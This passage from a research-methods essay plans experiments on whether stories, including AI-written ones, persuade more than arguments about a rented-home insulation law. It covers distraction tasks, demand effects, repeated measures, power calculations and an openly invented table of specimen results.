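- **Creating distractions.** Zwarun and Hall let some viewers hear other participants' videos and sent them five unrelated messages on the screen.

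A drop in transportation did not always reduce persuasion. In Zwarun and Hall's *Distraction, Narrative Transportation, and Need for Cognition* (2012), 160 people watched one of two short films set in an imaginary future, about privacy or the environment. Isberner and colleagues list this study among those in which changing transportation did not produce a matching change in persuasion.

The word-hunting task in Green and Brock's fourth experiment may have weakened the story's effect by more than the drop in transportation can explain. Readers given ordinary instructions agreed with the story's beliefs 0.36 points more than the control group did, while those hunting for words agreed only 0.15 points more. The task therefore removed more than half of the story's effect, although it lowered transportation by only about 0.3 points on the 1-to-7 scale. Chance could have exaggerated the reduction,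 but the task probably also affected readers in another way, such as by drawing their attention away from the story's meaning.

Interrupting a story also has side effects. In Wang and Calder's *Media Transportation and Advertising* (2006), 56 students read a four-page story with an advertisement for the hamburger chain Wendy's in the middle or at the end. When the advertisement came at the end, highly transported readers rated Wendy's higher than less transported readers did (5.36 compared with 4.04 out of 7). When it came in the middle, they rated Wendy's lower (2.96 compared with 4.57) and found the advertisement more intrusive. The students rated a restaurant chain, so the study doesn't show whether interruptions weaken a story's own message. But a sense of intrusion could affect readers' answers about a law, apart from any loss of absorption.

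In five studies in *Persuasion, Interrupted*, Kupor and Tormala (2015) found that brief interruptions could also make people think more about a message and be more persuaded by it.

For the insulation test, the counting task is the best of these options. Some readers of Ines's story and some readers of the argument would count numbers while reading, and the rest would count afterwards, so that everyone does the same work. If the story persuades by absorbing readers, counting during reading should reduce its persuasive effect more than the argument's. Everyone should also answer a few comprehension questions, in case counting simply made the text harder to understand. Researchers shouldn't drop readers who answer badly, because the remaining readers in the two groups might no longer be comparable.

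Such an experiment has to be large. If counting lowers transportation by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of transportation changes attitudes by 0.35 standard deviations, the story's effect would fall by 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting that drop takes about 800 readers per group, even without a comparison with the argument. Isberner and colleagues had 28 per group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. Their result is promising but needs repeating.

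### Asking about the law without revealing the purpose

If people answer a question about insulating rented homes, read about Ines's cold flat and then see the same question again, many will guess what the study is about. Some may report more support to help the researchers (a demand effect). Others may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent. The first question could also work as a warning and make readers more critical of the story.

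Demand effects seem to be a smaller problem than researchers once feared. *Demand effects in survey experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2019) repeated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people what the researchers were trying to show did not change the results, and even paying them to answer as expected didn't consistently change them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

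Asking people the same question twice may also make the measured effect too small. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little sign of bias in six experiments. But *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all. Effects were smaller in 16 of the 18 cases when people answered twice.

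Nine of those cases resemble a test of stories, because different people received different information. All nine effects shrank, by between 10% and 56%, with an average of about a quarter. In one sample, for example, telling people how little the United States spends on foreign aid raised support by 0.089 on a 0-to-1 scale when they answered only afterwards, and by 0.065 when they answered both before and afterwards.

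Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most experiments, even very short ones, because it makes the estimates much more precise. The earlier answer helps to predict the later one, which leaves less unexplained variation. If the two answers correlate at *r*, the test needs only 1 − *r*² times as many readers, or 36% as many when *r* is .8.

The table applies this to an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The correlations are assumptions.

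| Design | Readers needed per group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the law only after the text | 1,600 | Many more readers |
| Ask before and after in one survey (*r* = .8) | 580, or 1,020 if the effect shrinks by a quarter | May put readers on their guard |
| Ask in a separate survey one or two weeks earlier (*r* = .7) | 820, so recruit 1,020 if a fifth don't return | Takes longer and loses people |
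| Ask about related views beforehand, and about the law only afterwards (*r* = .5) | 1,200 | Gains less precision |

The separate survey is the best choice if the budget allows. Isberner and colleagues used one, with a gap of one to two weeks. The survey should include filler questions about other subjects so that the questions about insulation don't stand out. In a test of many policies, the questions about the other policies can serve as filler.

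Jordan and colleagues repeated six experiments, but none used a story. Asking for people's views on the law beforehand could warn them that the text is meant to persuade, and this might reduce a story's effect more than an argument's if stories persuade partly by hiding their purpose. Researchers can check by asking only a random half of each group beforehand. If the question weakens the story's effect more than the argument's, it has distorted the comparison.

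Where doubts remain, researchers can measure how easily participants change their answers to please them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed deliberately encouraging such demand effects to see how large they could be, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In the insulation test, researchers could tell some people that they expect readers to support the law more, and others that they expect readers to support it less. If these hints moved answers by 1 point in either direction, an unspoken wish to please would be unlikely to explain a 7-point effect.

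### Asking again later

A second survey about a month after reading would show whether the story's effect lasts, and whether its lead over the argument grows or shrinks. People should answer the same questions about the law without rereading the text or seeing a reminder of it.

Answering a survey on the first day may fix an opinion in someone's memory. To test this, researchers can randomly choose some readers to answer only the later survey. If the story has less effect on them than on people who answered both surveys, the first survey helped preserve the effect.

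Later surveys need extra readers because effects fade and people drop out. If the advantage over a placebo falls to 0.20, detecting it takes about 400 people per group, or 570 recruits per group if 30% don't return. Dropout can also bias the result. If people who disliked Ines's story refuse to come back, the story will look more persuasive than it was. Researchers should report how many people each group lost, and whether those who left had different opinions at the start from those who stayed.

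### Letting people choose what to read

An experiment that assigns texts can't show whether anyone would choose to read them. To measure this, researchers could show people a list of titles and let them open one or none. One group's list would include Ines's story, another's would include the argument, and a control group's would include only unrelated texts. Everyone would then answer the questions about the law, whatever they opened.

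Suppose 60% of people open the story when it is on the list, and it raises those readers' support by 5 points. Only 30% open the argument, but it raises their support by 7 points. Averaged over everyone who saw the list, the story raises support by 3 points and the argument by 2.1, so the story has more influence even though the argument is more persuasive per reader.

The average should include people who opened nothing. Comparing only those who chose the story with those who chose the argument would confuse the texts' effects with differences between the people. Each text also needs several titles, or one unusually catchy title could determine the result.

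A separate task can show whether stories work best on people who like them. Researchers would ask everyone whether they would rather read a story or an argument, then assign one at random regardless of their answer. They could compare the effects of the two texts among people with the same preference.

### How many readers

The number of readers a test needs depends on the smallest effect it should be able to detect. The calculation starts with the standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate is off because of chance. If scores are in standard deviations and each group has *n* readers, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*).

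Researchers normally call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the chance that a real effect will pass this threshold. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, making 2.8 in total:

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², which researchers usually round to 16/*d*².

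| True effect (*d*) | A comparison where it might occur | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | AI story and placebo | About 200 |
| 0.10 | AI story and content-matched argument | About 1,600 |
| 0.03 | Stories by two almost equally persuasive authors | About 18,000 |

Halving the effect a test must detect quadruples the number of readers it needs. A test large enough to show that AI stories persuade people may therefore be far too small to show whether they persuade better than arguments do.

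Detecting an interaction of 0.10 between author and form takes twice as many readers per group, about 3,200 in each of four groups, or 12,800 altogether.

### How many topics

These numbers are for an effect that is the same for every topic, but a story might be more persuasive than an argument by 0.25 on insulation and less persuasive by 0.05 on library hours. Suppose the true difference averages 0.10 across all the policies researchers might have chosen, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 0.15 is an assumption, but O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for stories implies a slightly larger value.

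The result now also depends on which policies the researchers happened to draw. With *k* policies, each used equally often in both groups, the squared standard error has two parts:

2/*n* + 0.15²/*k*

The 2/*n* term comes from differences between readers, and the other term comes from differences between policies. With 1,570 readers per group, 2/*n* is 0.00127. With 20 policies, the other term is 0.0225/20, or 0.00113. They add up to 0.00240, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.049.

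A true effect of 0.10 is then 2.04 standard errors from zero, barely above the threshold of 1.96, so power is only about 53%. With 100 policies, the standard error falls to 0.039 and the effect is 2.58 standard errors from zero, so power rises to 73%.

| Policies | Power with 1,570 readers per group | Readers per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | Impossible |
| 20 | 53% | About 13,000 |
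| 100 | 73% | About 1,900 |

With five policies, no number of readers is enough, because more readers reduce only the 2/*n* part. On these assumptions, a test needs at least 18 policies to reach 80% power, however many readers it has. Asking readers about the law beforehand doesn't lower that minimum, since it reduces only the variation between readers.

Researchers who care only about the insulation law can leave out the second part, but then their conclusions apply only to that law. Using several stories for each policy can't make up for having too few policies.

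### A specimen result

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show what researchers might report from a test with 100 policies and 1,900 readers in each of the five groups, if 70% of readers returned a month later. Scores for texts opposing a policy are reversed, so positive numbers mean movement towards the text's position. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Invented comparison | Attitude, same day (points out of 100) | Attitude, one month later (points out of 100) | Signed a petition (percentage points) |
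|---|---|---|---|
| AI story minus placebo | 6.5 (4.7 to 8.3) | 4.0 (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.0 (0.9 to 5.1) |
| AI story minus AI argument | 1.0 (−0.8 to 2.8) | 1.6 (−0.4 to 3.6) | 1.8 (−0.3 to 3.9) |
| AI story minus human story | 0.4 (−1.4 to 2.2) | 0.2 (−1.8 to 2.2) | −0.3 (−2.4 to 1.8) |
| Interaction | 0.3 (−2.1 to 2.7) | 0.5 (−2.3 to 3.3) | 1.2 (−1.6 to 4.0) |

The AI stories clearly changed opinions, and part of the effect lasted for a month. They also led more people to sign. The other differences are not significant, though some may not be zero.

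To interpret a null result, researchers need to decide before the test how large a difference would matter. Suppose they chose 2.5 points, which is 0.10 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of 25. On the day of reading, the interval for the difference between AI and human stories lies between −2.5 and 2.5, so they could say the two were about equally persuasive. The interval for the difference between the AI story and argument extends to 2.8, so that comparison is inconclusive because the story could still have an advantage large enough to matter.

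An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, for instance if stories are more persuasive than arguments on housing but less persuasive on taxes. So researchers should also estimate how much the true effects vary between policies.

If the AI story fails to beat even the placebo, the next step is to check whether the argument beat it. If the argument also failed, the likely reasons are that people already had firm views or that the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change. If only the story failed, the process measures can help explain why. Low transportation suggests that the story was dull, and wrong answers about its claims suggest that readers missed the point.

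Readers can also be absorbed in a story, understand its message and still reject it. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* considers this possibility after reporting that an *X-Files* episode failed to spread conspiracy beliefs. It suggests that transportation may not be enough to persuade a sceptical audience, and that the story may also need strong arguments. Researchers could investigate this in the insulation test by giving some readers a version in which Ines's landlord hears the best case for the law and can't answer it.
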